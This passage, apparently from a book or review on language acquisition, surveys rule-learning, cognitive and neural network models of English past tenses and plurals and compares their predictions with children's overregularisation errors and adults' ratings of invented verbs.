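Raymond Mooney and Mary Elaine Califf first tried existing rule learners on the past tense, but these need examples of wrong answers as well as right ones. An obvious way to supply wrong answers is to pair each verb with the other words in the training set. A learner trained this way is likely to adopt the rule that a past tense is any word that begins with the stem. "Acted" begins with "act", and probably no other word in the set does, so the rule recognises regular past forms almost perfectly, which is what the training rewards. But it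 can't produce them, which is the intended task, because it doesn't specify the ending. Their system FOIDL instead treats any output other than the correct one as wrong, so it doesn't need a list of wrong answers.

FOIDL learns its most general rule first and puts later rules in front of it. On ordinary spelling it soon finds "add 'ed'", which fails for "bake" and "sleep", but it keeps the rule and leaves those verbs for later. It then tries "add 'd'", which works for "bake" but would turn "act" into "actd", so it adds conditions until the new rule no longer breaks verbs that the list already gets right. The result is "if the verb ends in e, add 'd'". These later rules can have exceptions too. Changing y to "ied" gives the wrong form for "delay", but FOIDL keeps that rule if it helps more verbs than it harms, and adds another rule in front of it for "delay". Verbs that fit no adequate rule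 go on a memorised list at the top. With 500 training verbs, FOIDL memorised 38 on average.

Mooney and Califf printed the program that FOIDL learned from 250 verbs, leaving out the memorised ones. In plain English it reads:

1. If the verb ends in "ep", replace "ep" with "pt".
2. If it ends in "ry", replace the y with "ied".
3. If it ends in "ly", replace the y with "ied".
4. If it begins with s and ends with m, add "med".
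5. If it ends in "ur", add "red".
6. If it ends in e, add "d".
7. Otherwise, add "ed".

The first rule that fits gives the answer. Here is what the list produces for five verbs, assuming that none of them is among the memorised ones:

| Verb | Rule that applies | Output | Correct form |
|---|---|---|---|
| bake | 6 | baked | baked |
| sleep | 1 | slept | slept |
| go | 7 | goed | went |
| swim | 4 | swimmed | swam |
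| step | 1 | stpt | stepped |

"Goed" is ordinary overregularisation, and "swimmed" would be too if rule 4 were a real rule of English. Rules 1 and 4 both fit all the training verbs but make errors on other verbs. Rule 4 probably comes from a few verbs that happened to be in the sample, such as "slam" and "skim", and it turns "seem" into "seemmed". Rule 1 correctly removes one of the two e's in "sleep" and "creep", but it doesn't check that there are two, so it also removes the only vowel in "step".

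FOIDL was still more accurate than the SPA. On the phonetic version of the task, it did better with 100 training verbs than the SPA did with 500. Its advantage came largely from ordering its rules. An otherwise similar program without ordered rules fitted the quirks of its training verbs too closely and did much worse on new ones.

FOIDL has an obvious flaw as a model of a child. It overregularises a verb only while the verb is missing from its memorised list, so a single example of "went" permanently ends the error, but Brian had said "went" at least 21 times before his first recorded "goed". Mooney and Califf made no psychological claims for the program, though they suggested that a version that fitted its training data less closely might reproduce U-shaped learning, as Ling and Marinov's program had, because it could ignore an exception until it had enough evidence for it.

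### Rules with confidence scores

In FOIDL's list, a rule based on two or three verbs can override one based on hundreds. The linguists Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes designed a program, now usually called the Minimal Generalization Learner, that weighs the evidence for each rule. *Modeling English Past Tense Intuitions with Minimal Generalization* (2002) explains how it builds rules from pairs of words.

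The program starts with "miss/missed" and makes a rule for that one word, which adds t after "miss". It does the same for "press/pressed". It then merges the two rules by keeping what their contexts share and replacing the rest with a variable. Both verbs end in s, and their vowels have several features in common, so the merged rule adds t to any verb that ends in a vowel of that kind plus s. Further merging produces broader rules, up to one that adds d to any verb. The program also learns separate sound rules, which change that d to t in "missed" and insert a vowel in "needed". The narrow rules stay in the grammar alongside the broad ones.

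Each rule has a scope, which is the number of training verbs it could apply to, and a number of hits, which is how many of those it gets right. Its reliability is hits divided by scope. A rule that is right for 5 verbs out of 5 therefore has a higher reliability than one that is right for 1,000 out of 1,020, although the second has far more evidence behind it. To correct for this, the program calculates a confidence score:

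p* = (hits + 0.5) ÷ (scope + 1)

confidence = p* − z × √(p*(1 − p*) ÷ scope)

The modeller chooses z, and a larger value penalises small samples more heavily. With z = 1.15, which corresponds to a 75% confidence interval, the calculation goes like this:

| | 5 out of 5 | 1,000 out of 1,020 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 1.000 | 0.980 |
| p* | 0.917 | 0.980 |
| Amount subtracted | 0.142 | 0.005 |
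| Confidence | 0.775 | 0.975 |

The well-supported rule now scores higher despite its 20 failures. When the program receives a new verb, it finds the applicable rule with the highest confidence score for each kind of change and gives the resulting form that score. For "spling", it can produce both "splinged" and "splung" and rate one above the other.

Confidence scores do not prevent every bad generalisation. Some dialects have "burnt" and "spelt", with a t where the regular ending would be d. Albright and Hayes considered how a program that has learned 500 regular and 100 irregular verbs would process "burnt". It already has a good rule that adds t after obstruents (consonants such as p, s and g, which obstruct the flow of air), with 300 hits in a scope of 360. Merging that rule with the single exception "burnt" gives a broader one, "add t after any consonant", with 301 hits in a scope of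 511. The broader rule's reliability is still 0.59, so the program would rate "prant" as a tolerable past tense for the invented verb "pran", although the linguists believe English has no such pattern.

Albright and Hayes remedy this by checking how the broad rule performs on words the narrow rule doesn't cover, where it is right for only 1 in 151. Since nearly all the broad rule's successes are words that the narrow rule also covers, the program lowers its confidence in the broad rule to match its performance on the remaining words. However, the people they tested gave forms like "prant" surprisingly high ratings, and the model matched those ratings best with this safeguard switched off. Albright and Hayes suspected that Americans rated these forms highly because they know "burnt" from literature and find it prestigious, but conceded that they had not yet shown the safeguard was needed.

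### Where even "-ed" sounds better

Albright and Hayes trained the program on 4,253 English verbs. In a separate check, they repeatedly held back a tenth of the verbs, trained the program on the rest, and had it inflect the ones held back. Its first choice was the regular form for virtually every verb, including the irregular ones. They thought this was right, because people produce irregular forms only when they have memorised them. The program also correctly inflected Prasada and Pinker's "ploamph", which networks of the 1986 type had failed to do.

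On this account, overregularisation starts once the broad regular rule has the highest score and the speaker cannot recall the exception. Hearing more exceptions would hardly weaken the rule. In the "burnt" example, the rule's reliability falls only from 500 out of 600 to 500 out of 601. Memory for individual verbs, which is outside the rule system, has to end the errors.

The more demanding test used 41 invented verbs. People produced the verbs' past forms in one experiment and rated past forms from 1 to 7 in another. The two linguists chose the verbs to separate contexts that favour a regular form from contexts that favour an irregular one. "Blafe" should sound especially good as a regular verb, "spling" as an irregular one and "bize" as either, while "gude" has no strong support in either direction. English verbs ending in the voiceless sounds f, th, s or sh are always regular, so the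 program has a narrow rule with very high confidence that covers "blafe".

People's ratings correlated with the program's scores across the verbs, at 0.745 for regular forms and 0.570 for irregular ones. The correlations were lower when people supplied the forms themselves, at 0.695 and 0.333. People preferred regular forms overall, but they liked them more in contexts where the program had a highly reliable regular rule. Competition from irregular forms did not fully explain this difference. For instance, "splinged" does not sound poor merely because "splung" sounds good.

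A single rule that treats all verbs alike does not predict these differences. Albright and Hayes (2003), in *Rules vs. Analogy in English Past Tenses*, argued that speakers learn many rules, including several for regular verbs. To test analogy as an alternative, they built a model that judged new forms only by their similarity to known verbs. It missed patterns that depend on abstract features of sound, and it sometimes favoured an implausible form because of one very similar verb.

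This was evidence against only one analogical model. In their 2002 paper, they had reported that they could not find settings at which another analogical model, by the linguist Royal Skousen, correlated well with their data. Steve Chandler's reply, *The English past tense*, claims that Skousen's model does as well as theirs without storing any general rules. Blything and his colleagues likewise attribute the effect of similarity on children's regular forms to analogy. The ratings are strong evidence against a single rule for regular verbs, but they don't establish whether people have many rules or none.

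### How many exceptions can a rule survive?

In the Minimal Generalization Learner, a rule can be more or less trustworthy. The linguist Charles Yang instead proposed a sharp limit in *The Price of Linguistic Productivity* (2016). Under his Tolerance Principle, a rule that could apply to N items is productive only if it has at most N/ln N exceptions, where ln is the natural logarithm.

The derivation compares two ways of finding a past form. With a rule, a speaker first searches a list of the e exceptions, from most to least frequent, and applies the rule if the verb is not there, so every regular verb requires a search of the whole list. Without a rule, the speaker searches a single list of all N past forms, also ordered by frequency. The learner adopts the rule if it makes the average search shorter.

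Yang assumes that word frequencies follow Zipf's law, so that the second commonest word occurs half as often as the commonest, the third a third as often, and so on. The chance of needing the word at rank i is then 1/(i × H_N), where H_N = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N. Reaching that word takes i steps, so each rank contributes i × 1/(i × H_N) = 1/H_N to the average. The full list therefore takes N/H_N steps. With the rule, a proportion e/N of the words are exceptions and take e/H_e steps on average, while the others take e steps. The rule saves time when

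(e/N)(e/H_e) + (1 − e/N)e < N/H_N

For large N, H_N is close to ln N. If e is small compared with N, the left side is close to e. The limit then simplifies to e < N/ln N.

For 100 verbs, N/ln N is 21.7, so the rule stays productive with up to 21 exceptions. (Calculating both sides of the inequality exactly gives 23, so the short formula slightly understates the limit.) A learner who knows 120 irregular verbs needs about 800 verbs in total before "add -ed" becomes productive. By Marcus's figures, 14% of the 1,000 most frequent English verbs are irregular, which gives 140 exceptions, just within the limit of 144.

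The permitted share of exceptions shrinks as the vocabulary grows, from 22% of 100 verbs to 14% of 1,000, so a small vocabulary is an advantage. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (Kodner, Payne and Heinz, 2023) puts most children's vocabularies at under 1,000 words around the age of three. *Re-Evaluating the Evaluation of Neural Morphological Inflection Models* (Kodner, Khalifa and colleagues, 2023) concludes that children learn most of their inflection from only hundreds of different words, whatever the language.

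On this account, a child begins to overregularise once the number of exceptions falls below the limit. Before then, she memorises "walked" like any other word. Afterwards, the rule produces "goed" whenever she fails to retrieve "went". The errors end as she remembers each exception better, but the rule stays productive unless the number of exceptions rises above the limit again.

Yang checked the timing against Adam's recordings. By the time Adam said "feeled", at 2 years 11 months, he had used about 300 different verbs on tape, 57 of them irregular. The limit for 300 verbs is 52 exceptions, so the rule should not quite have been productive. Yang suggested that the recordings had missed some rarer verbs, which are mostly regular. This is plausible, since another 31 regular verbs would have been enough, but it also shows how much the test depends on estimating what a child knows. Brian's errors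 began in earnest soon after regular verbs overtook irregular ones in his speech, when close to half of the verbs counted would still have been exceptions. That is more than the limit allows, unless he knew many regular verbs that he did not use on tape.

### Searching for a rule that passes

A learner also needs a way to choose which rules to test against the limit. In *The Greedy and Recursive Search for Morphological Productivity* (2021), Caleb Belth, Yang and three colleagues supplied one. Their program takes the most common pattern in the vocabulary and counts its exceptions. If the number is within the limit, the program adopts the pattern as a rule and memorises the exceptions. Otherwise, it divides the vocabulary by some property of the words, such as their final sound or gender, and repeats the process in each part.

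German plurals show why this helps. Suppose a child knows 200 nouns and the most common plural ending, -n, covers 80 of them. The other 120 are exceptions, far above the limit of 37, so -n fails as a general rule. But if 70 of the nouns are feminine and 62 of these take -n, there are only 8 exceptions, below the limit of 16 for 70 nouns. The program therefore adopts "add -n to feminine nouns" and keeps searching among the remaining nouns. It would then overregularise any feminine noun whose irregular plural it could not retrieve.

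Belth and his colleagues trained the program on words from speech addressed to children. They reported that it reproduced patterns in children's development and that its answers for invented words were closer to people's answers than those of neural networks trained on much more data.

Repeatedly dividing the vocabulary can produce accidental rules, much as FOIDL did with verbs like "slam", because the limit allows a larger share of exceptions in smaller groups. For five words, N/ln N is 3.1, so a pattern that only two of the five follow would pass. The exact inequality gives the same result.

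### Nine nouns, and the objections

Kathryn Schuler, Yang and Elissa Newport tested the principle with invented languages in *Testing the Tolerance Principle* (2016). Children learned nine nouns and their plural markers. In the first language, five nouns shared a marker and the other four each had their own. In the second, three nouns shared a marker and six were exceptions. The limit for nine nouns is 4.1 exceptions, so the shared marker should be productive in the first language but not in the second, even though it was the most common marker in both.

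The children largely behaved as predicted. They used the shared marker for almost all new nouns in the first language and much less often in the second. Adults' choices differed less sharply between the languages and were closer to the frequencies they had heard. This is good evidence that children are sensitive to the number of exceptions. But most nouns were regular in one language and only a minority were in the other, so a rule of thumb such as "generalise if more than half the nouns agree" makes the same prediction. Testing the formula itself would require languages with proportions of exceptions close to the limit, and vocabularies large enough for the limit to fall well below half.

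In *On the Intolerance of the Tolerance Principle* (2018), Vsevolod Kapatsinski objected that the Tolerance Principle is all or nothing. The ratings that Albright and Hayes collected raise the same difficulty, because they vary by degrees even among regular forms. Yang answers that ratings measure more than the ability to produce a form, and that children's own errors are close to all or nothing, since over-irregularisation is very rare compared with overregularisation. This contrast is real, but a learner with graded confidence and one very strong rule could also produce it.

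In another 2018 commentary, Eva Wittenberg and Ray Jackendoff questioned whether people actually carry out this search. Many theories of word retrieval propose that people consider many words at once, not one after another. In defence of an ordered search, Yang has cited work by Wayne Murray and Kenneth Forster, who found that a word's frequency rank is a better predictor of how quickly people recognise it than its frequency. This finding supports the ordering, but it does not establish that speakers check every exception before they say "walked".

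Yang's derivation also underestimates how often English exceptions are used. It gives them a share e/N of all uses, as if they were no more frequent than other words, but irregular verbs, though few, account for most of the verb tokens that children hear. If their share is 75%, the same search model allows about 365 exceptions among 1,000 verbs, compared with about 150 under Yang's assumption. A child could then adopt "add -ed" much earlier, which would fit Brian's case better. But the limit would no longer be N/ln N and would vary with how often people use the exceptions.

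## 2002 to 2013: how the errors end when nobody corrects them

By the age of ten, most English-speaking children have almost stopped saying "goed", although hardly anyone has told them it is wrong. Hearing "went" does not obviously rule out "goed", because some verbs have two past forms, such as "dived" and "dove".

This puzzle is part of what linguists call the logical problem of language acquisition. Steven Pinker explained it by comparing the set of forms a child accepts with the set adults accept. If the child's set lacks "mice", she will find out when she hears an adult use the word. But if her set contains everything in the adult language plus "mouses", every adult sentence will be consistent with it. Some linguists concluded that children must have inborn constraints that make up for the missing correction.

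In *Linguistic Self-Correction in the Absence of Feedback*, Ramscar and Yarlett (2007) trace the claim that parents do not reliably correct grammar to a 1970 study by Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon. They add that later work by Chouinard and Clark found more feedback than researchers had supposed. Parents may, for instance, react slightly differently to ungrammatical sentences, but nobody had shown how a child could use such weak hints to identify the error. MacWhinney (2004) sets out the argument in *A multiple process solution to the logical problem of language acquisition* before offering alternatives. The argument also holds that children tend to ignore correction when they get it.

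### Blocking, pre-emption and entrenchment

On the dual-route account, the errors end once the child's memory of "went" is strong enough to block the rule every time, and she never has to learn that "goed" is wrong. But this account assumes without explanation that a stored form blocks the rule.

Pre-emption is an inference from what other people choose to say. A speaker who wanted the past tense of "go" could have said "goed" but said "went". A child who keeps hearing this can conclude that "goed" is not an option, provided she realises that the two forms mean the same thing.

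In entrenchment, the more often a child hears a verb in its familiar uses, the less willing she becomes to use it in a new way. Hearing "goes" and "going" therefore also makes her less likely to say "goed", without her having to make any judgement about meaning.

| Explanation | What works against "goed" | Do "goes" and "going" count? |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | A memory of "went" strong enough to retrieve | No |
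| Pre-emption | Hearing "went" where "goed" would have served | No |
| Entrenchment | Hearing the verb often, in any form | Yes |

Perfors, Tenenbaum and Wonnacott (2010), in *Variability, negative evidence, and the acquisition of verb argument constructions*, review the evidence from sentence patterns. Adults say "Jonathan confessed the truth to Doug" but not "Jonathan confessed Doug the truth", although "told Doug the truth" is fine. Children respond to pre-emption from about four and a half, but there are few data on younger children. Even children under three extend rare verbs to wrong patterns more readily than common verbs. This frequency effect fits entrenchment, but a common verb also gives more opportunities for pre-emption. Perek and Goldberg (2017) found more direct evidence for pre-emption with an invented language. When participants met a verb in only one construction, even where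 the other would have suited the meaning, they became much more cautious about using it in the other.

### What ten uses of "went" can prove

A learner can also treat the absence of a form as statistical evidence against it. Suppose "went" and "goed" were equally acceptable and speakers chose between them at random. The chance of hearing "went" ten times and "goed" never would be (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. If only "went" is acceptable, the chance is 1. Ten uses of "went" therefore shift the odds by a factor of 1,024 towards "went" being the only acceptable form. A child who began at 1,000 to 1 in favour of both forms being acceptable would end at roughly even odds.

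The inference is weaker if the second form is merely uncommon. If speakers said "goed" one time in ten, a run of ten "wents" would have a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and it would take a run of 66 to bring the probability below 1 in 1,024. The only evidence comes from places where a speaker needs the past tense of "go", so the absence of "goed" from a conversation about tomorrow doesn't count.

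Brian had heard "went" well over a thousand times before his first recorded "goed", so by this calculation he should never have made the error. Either children do not draw the inference as efficiently as the calculation assumes, or they can know that "went" is right and still fail to say it.

Ramscar and Yarlett tested the second possibility with plurals. Twelve children with an average age of about four produced forms such as "mouses" for 51% of irregular nouns and the correct plural for only 20%. When one puppet said "mice" and another said "mouses", the children picked the adult form 66% of the time, so they knew more of the correct plurals than they produced. But for nouns they had just overregularised, they picked the adult form only 45% of the time, which is close to guessing. This suggests that failure to retrieve the correct plural doesn't fully explain many of these errors.

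### Why memory might beat the rule

Taatgen and Anderson (2002), in *Why do children learn to say “Broke”?*, built a model that learns to prefer stored forms. They used ACT-R, a general theory of human cognition that runs as a computer program. To produce a past tense, the model can at first retrieve a stored form, copy the pattern of another verb by analogy, or leave the stem unchanged. It estimates the value of each strategy as

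expected outcome = P × G − C

where P is the probability of success, G the value of reaching the goal and C the cost in time. The strategy with the highest value usually goes first, though random noise sometimes promotes another. If it fails, the model tries the next.

Each stored form has an activation, the logarithm of a sum over its past uses. A use at age t contributes t^(−0.4), so one from 100 days ago counts about a sixth as much as one from yesterday. If the activation falls below a threshold, the model cannot retrieve the form.

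The model has no -ed rule at the start. Occasionally it forms a past tense by analogy with a regular verb such as "work", first copying the suffix from "worked" and then keeping the stem unchanged. With enough practice, ACT-R merges these two steps into a single rule, "add -ed to the stem", which no longer needs the example. The rule appears in the second simulated month, and by about the fourth it is a better fallback than the bare stem. From then on, when the model fails to retrieve "broke", it usually produces "breaked" instead of "break".

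Taatgen and Anderson gave the model 478 verbs at realistic frequencies, with no sudden growth in vocabulary. Only about a quarter of the tokens were regular. The model received two past forms for every one it produced, and its only feedback was the time each strategy took. Its errors with irregular verbs appeared just as it began marking regular verbs reliably, as in Adam's and Sarah's speech, and then gradually declined.

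The errors declined because each correct form the model heard made that form easier to retrieve. The model also stored its own mistakes, so "breaked" competed with "broke", but it heard only correct forms, and these eventually prevailed. When Taatgen and Anderson reduced the number of forms the model heard for each one it produced, it made more errors. They used this competition to explain an exchange that Courtney Cazden published in 1972. A child said that her teacher "holded" the baby rabbits. The adult used "held" in two follow-up questions, the second time asking whether the teacher had held them tightly, and the child replied, "No, she holded them loosely." In the model, saying "holded" and hearing "held" would each strengthen the form used.

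The model's overall accuracy hardly fell during the period of overregularisation, because forms like "breaked" mostly replaced bare stems like "break", which were also wrong. The usual overregularisation rate doesn't count bare stems.

In another run, regular verbs made up less than 10% of the verbs and less than 5% of the tokens. The model still acquired the rule, only slightly later. Under Yang's Tolerance Principle, a rule cannot have so many exceptions, so the two theories differ on whether regular verbs must be numerous.

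The model's weak point is its explanation of why retrieval wins. Taatgen and Anderson set a penalty of 0.6 for adding a suffix, on the grounds that the result may need adjusting to sound right, and 0.9 for leaving the verb bare, because the speaker must then add a word like "yesterday". They accept that a regular pattern with no such penalty would dominate. The model therefore explains blocking only if adding a suffix takes speakers more effort than recall, and the simulation could not establish that it does.

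It also has no representation of sounds, so it cannot produce "brang". Taatgen and Dijkstra (2003) extended it in *Constraints on Generalization* to make errors of that kind from irregular examples. The original paper suggested that such errors are rare because a pattern like "ring/rang" fits few verbs, so a rule for it would get too little practice to compete.

### Practising "rats" to learn "mice"

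Irregular plurals are a convenient test of recovery because children learn them slowly. Unlike irregular verbs, they are rare in speech, and even nine-year-olds get some common ones wrong.

Ramscar and Yarlett proposed that a picture of several mice activates both the memory of "mice" and the habit of ending plurals in -s. The habit strengthens faster at first because so many nouns share it, but it levels off while the memory of "mice" is still getting stronger. If so, trying to name the picture should help a child who already remembers "mice" fairly well learn to say it, even if she says "mouses" on that attempt.

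Thirty children, aged six and a half on average, named the same pictures four times in a 20-minute session. An experimenter praised every answer, right or wrong. Between the first and second halves of the session, correct irregular plurals rose from 2.5 to 2.8 out of six. Children who had started with some command of these plurals improved from 3.6 to 4.0, while those with almost none fell from 0.6 to 0.4. Chance would tend to bring the two groups' scores closer together, so it is unlikely to explain why they moved apart. The effect was small, though, and the children were practising the irregular nouns themselves.

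Ramscar, Dye and McCauley (2013), in *Error and expectation in language learning*, made a stranger prediction, that practice on regular plurals alone could reduce errors like "mouses". They used the Rescorla–Wagner model, which psychologists developed to explain animal learning. In a 1968 experiment by Robert Rescorla, rats learned that a tone predicted a shock. Other rats had equally many shocks after tones but also heard tones with no shock, and they learned the connection less well. An expected event that fails to happen is therefore evidence. The model changes the strength V of the link between each cue present and an outcome by

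ΔV = β(λ − ΣV)

where β is the learning rate, ΣV is the total expectation from all the cues present, and λ is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it does not.

Suppose a child sees several mice. The cue "several things" predicts a final -s with strength 0.8, the cue "mice-like things" predicts it with strength 0, and β is 0.1. An adult says "mice". The expected -s does not come, so both links change by 0.1 × (0 − 0.8) = −0.08, even though nobody has corrected the child. Later encounters with rats and dogs strengthen the first link again, but the second stays negative. After many such encounters, the sight of mice in particular counts against adding -s.

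In this model, practice with regular plurals strengthens the general expectation of -s and weakens misleading links from general cues to words that are expected but don't occur. The first effect is stronger in young learners, so their errors increase. Once the expectation of -s has nearly stopped growing, the same practice should make "mice" more likely.

To test this, Ramscar and colleagues recruited 38 four-year-olds and 40 six-year-olds. The children first named pictures of six regular and six irregular nouns, in the singular and then the plural. One group then saw pictures of several rats, dolls and other things with regular plurals, and said whether a puppet had seen things with the same names before. These children did not have to name the pictures, and none of the pictures showed an irregular noun. The control group did a similar task with colours. Then all the children repeated the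 naming test.

After the practice with regular nouns, the six-year-olds' overregularisations fell from 2.25 to 1.5 out of six, while the four-year-olds' rose from 2.54 to 3.27. The control groups changed little. The older children got better at "mice" without hearing it. The earlier model, in which "mice" grows stronger through its own reactivation, does not obviously explain this.

The evidence for this bold prediction is limited. The test statistics imply that the main analysis included about 62 of the 78 children, and the article does not explain the difference. The article reports p < 0.02 for the four-year-olds' increase, but the reported t of 1.761 with 14 degrees of freedom corresponds to a one-tailed p of about 0.05. A second scoring method, which ranked uninflected nouns between errors and correct plurals, gave a clearer decline. Unlike the children's practice, the simulated practice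 included one encounter with "mice". A change within one session cannot show that children recover this way over several years.

### How much absence should count

A learner who treats absence as evidence has to decide how much absence is enough. Perfors and colleagues argued that the learner can work this out from other words, and they borrowed an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. If every bag of marbles you have opened contained a single colour, one black marble from a new bag suggests that the rest are black, but it is weak evidence if those bags held mixed colours.

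Their model treats verbs as bags and sentence constructions as colours. It learns how often each verb occurs in each construction and, at the same time, how much verbs in general stick to one. A parameter α expresses the second kind of knowledge: it is low if each verb has its own habits and high if all verbs follow the overall pattern. In the standard form of such a model, the probability that a verb's next use will be in a given construction is

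(k + αb) ÷ (n + α)

where the verb has occurred n times, k of them in that construction, and b is the construction's share of the whole language. Take a verb that has occurred four times, always in one of two equally common constructions. If α is 0.1, the other construction has a probability of 1.2%. If α is 100, it has a probability of 48%.

People show a similar contrast. In *Higher order inference in verb argument structure acquisition*, Wonnacott, Perfors and Tenenbaum taught learners invented languages that included some verbs with only four examples each. When every verb in the language appeared in only one construction, four examples were enough for learners to restrict a verb to its construction. When verbs generally appeared in both constructions, learners used even these verbs in both.

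Perfors and colleagues also trained their model on the verbs in speech addressed to children. It overgeneralised rare verbs more than common ones and learned the right patterns without correction. Because it contained no meanings for the constructions, it could not separate pre-emption from entrenchment. It also did not cover momentary failures to recall a word. Nearly every English verb has one past form, so a learner who had noticed this should give up "goed" after hearing "went" very few times. Explaining why real children make these errors for so long requires something more, such as the weak memories in Taatgen and Anderson's model.

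### Evidence about the exception itself

All these explanations require the learner to encounter the exceptional word. Blocking works only if the learner has stored "went", and pre-emption only if the learner has heard a speaker choose it. In the Rescorla–Wagner example, the link between mice and -s turns negative only because an adult said "mice" while the child was looking at mice. The six-year-olds who improved by looking at rats do not contradict this, since children of that age generally already know the correct irregular plurals. When Perfors and colleagues' model has no examples of a verb, it can only generalise from other verbs.

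Entrenchment has the loosest requirement for evidence, because any use of the verb counts. But a child who has heard only "strive" and "striving" might at most become wary of "strived". She could not learn "strove" from those forms, and Marcus notes that many adults say "strived" because they so seldom hear "strove".

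## 2018 to 2026: sequence-to-sequence networks take the past-tense test

One objection critics raised in 1988 to the first past-tense network was its poor accuracy. They estimated that it preferred the correct form for only about 67% of English verbs, and some of its errors, such as "membled" for "mailed", were unlike anything a child says. Most of its successors could process only words that fitted a fixed number of slots. In the mid-2010s, machine translation engineers developed sequence-to-sequence networks, which turn one string of symbols into another of any length. Kirov and Cotterell (2018) trained one on English verbs and argued in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* that it met most of the old objections.

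### One sound at a time

The 1986 network represented a verb as an unordered collection of three-sound chunks. "Slit" and "silt" have no chunk in common, so the network treated them as unrelated words. It also could not produce a past form by itself, so Rumelhart and McClelland had to list likely candidates for each verb by hand and pick the one closest to the network's output.

An encoder-decoder network needs neither of these devices. The encoder goes through the verb stem one sound at a time and turns each sound into a list of numbers that also reflects the sounds around it. The decoder then produces the past form, again one sound at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next sound and to stopping, based on the sounds it has already produced and the encoder's numbers. The weighting of those numbers, called attention, changes at each step, so the decoder can draw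 mainly on the part of the stem that matters for the next sound.

The probability of a whole past form is the product of the probabilities at each step:

p(past form | stem) = p(sound 1 | stem) × p(sound 2 | sound 1, stem) × … × p(stop | all the sounds, stem)

Suppose a half-trained network receives "cling". It is certain of the first two sounds, but gives the vowel of "cling" a probability of 0.6 and the vowel of "clung" 0.4. After "cling" it adds a d with probability 0.9 and otherwise stops, and after "clung" it always stops. The possible outputs then have these probabilities:

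- "clinged": 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54
- "clung": 0.4
- "cling": 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06

The network's answer is the most probable form, "clinged". If further training gives each of the two vowels a probability of 0.5, "clinged" falls to 0.45 and "clung" rises to 0.5, so the answer changes to "clung". A small adjustment to the weights can therefore turn an overregularisation into a correct form, or the reverse.

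### Nearly every regular verb

Kirov and Cotterell took 4,039 verbs, 168 of them irregular, from the CELEX lexical database. They trained the network on a random 80% of the verbs, in phonetic spelling, and kept the rest for development and testing. Each verb counted once, however common it is in speech, because some psychologists think that people ignore word frequency when they generalise. The network went through the training verbs 100 times. For comparison, they also ran Albright and Hayes's Minimal Generalization Learner, which learns many rules with confidence scores. The table shows the percentage of past forms that each learner got right.

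| | Regular verbs in training | New regular verbs | Irregular verbs in training | New irregular verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder network | 99.9 | 98.9 | 97.6 | 28.6 |
| Minimal Generalization Learner | 99.9 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The rule learner's zeros on irregular verbs count less against it than they might seem to, because Albright and Hayes assumed that people memorise those verbs separately. But the network handled both regular and irregular verbs with one set of weights, and it had no built-in information about which sounds resemble each other.

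The 28.6% comes from only five verbs. Three of them, "retell", "partake" and "withdraw", are prefixed versions of verbs in the training set. "Sling" resembles "fling" and "cling", and "forsake" resembles "take". The network overregularised all the other new irregular verbs, as in "throwed". Kirov and Cotterell considered this desirable, since a person who had never heard "threw" would probably say "throwed" too. But by the end of training, the network rarely made errors on irregular verbs it had seen, whereas children make them on verbs they know.

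The sequence-to-sequence network made very few errors on regular verbs, but these were odd: "traud" for "tried", "drooled" for "drawled" and "thun" for "thinned". It produced no blends such as "ated", which the critics had singled out in the 1986 network's output.

Irregular verbs as a group never clearly relapsed. But, as in Plunkett and Marchman's network, some individual verbs switched back and forth between correct and regularised forms while the training set stayed the same. For "cling", the network produced "clinged" on the fifth pass, "clung" on the eleventh, "clinged" again on the fourteenth and "clung" on the eighteenth, then relapsed once more before settling.

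In a second experiment, the network learned four forms of each verb at once, with a label in the input showing which form to produce. It needed fewer passes through the training data to learn the past tense, probably because the endings share a sound pattern. "Walks" and "walked" both end in voiceless sounds, and "begs" and "begged" in voiced ones. The critics had argued that separate networks for separate endings could never exploit such patterns.

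Kirov and Cotterell conceded some of the remaining objections. Their network received only sounds, so it could not give "write" and "right" different past tenses. It could probably also learn patterns that no human language has, such as saying every word backwards. They did not claim that it learned the way children do.

### A different seed, a different ranking

Kirov and Cotterell also tested their network on Albright and Hayes's invented verbs. Its probabilities for the past forms had a rank correlation with people's choices of 0.48 for regular forms and 0.45 for irregular ones. The rule learner managed 0.35 and 0.36. (A rank correlation is 1 if two lists are in the same order and around 0 if the orders are unrelated.)

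These figures came from a single trained network. In 2019 Maria Corkery, Yevgen Matusevych and Sharon Goldwater trained the same design several times with different random starting weights. The probabilities for invented verbs varied so much between runs that their correlation with people's answers also varied widely, and it was typically no higher than the rule learner's. The researchers then treated each network as one participant, sampled 100 past forms from each and pooled the results, but overall these still matched people's answers less well than the rule learner's did. They suspected that the networks were overconfident. If a network gives "-ed" a probability near 1 for almost every invented verb, the tiny differences between those probabilities poorly predict which forms people prefer.

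Wiemerslage, Dudy and Kann (2022), in *A Comprehensive Comparison of Neural Networks as Cognitive Models of Inflection*, compared these results with their own. They trained a transformer and four variants of the earlier network, an LSTM. In a transformer, every character can draw directly on every other instead of passing information along the word step by step. They trained each design ten times and averaged the probabilities. The table gives rank correlations with the past forms people produced and with people's ratings of those forms.

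| Learner | Produced forms: regular | Produced forms: irregular | Ratings: regular | Ratings: irregular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule learner | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Single LSTM, 2018 | 0.48 | 0.45 | – | – |
| Pooled LSTMs, 2019 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Averaged LSTMs of the same design, 2022 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| Averaged transformers, 2022 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

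The training sets differed slightly, so small gaps between the rows mean little. The pooled networks of 2019 did worse than the rule learner on three of the four measures and better on the fourth, regular forms that people produced. The rule learner also matched people's ratings better than any of the four LSTM variants did in 2022. The transformer did better than the rule learner on every measure.

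Wiemerslage and colleagues found no relationship between a network's accuracy and its agreement with human ratings across 35 combinations of network and word class in English and German (r = −0.17). Removing attention from the 2018 design cut its accuracy on new regular English verbs from 97% to 83%, but slightly improved its match with the irregular forms people produced. Kirov and Cotterell's 98.9% is therefore good evidence that a network can learn the regular pattern, but little evidence that it learns the pattern as people do.

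### Plurals with no majority

German plurals are a harder test than English verbs because no single pattern (-(e)n, -e, -er, -s or no ending) covers most nouns, and the supposed default, -s, is one of the rare ones.

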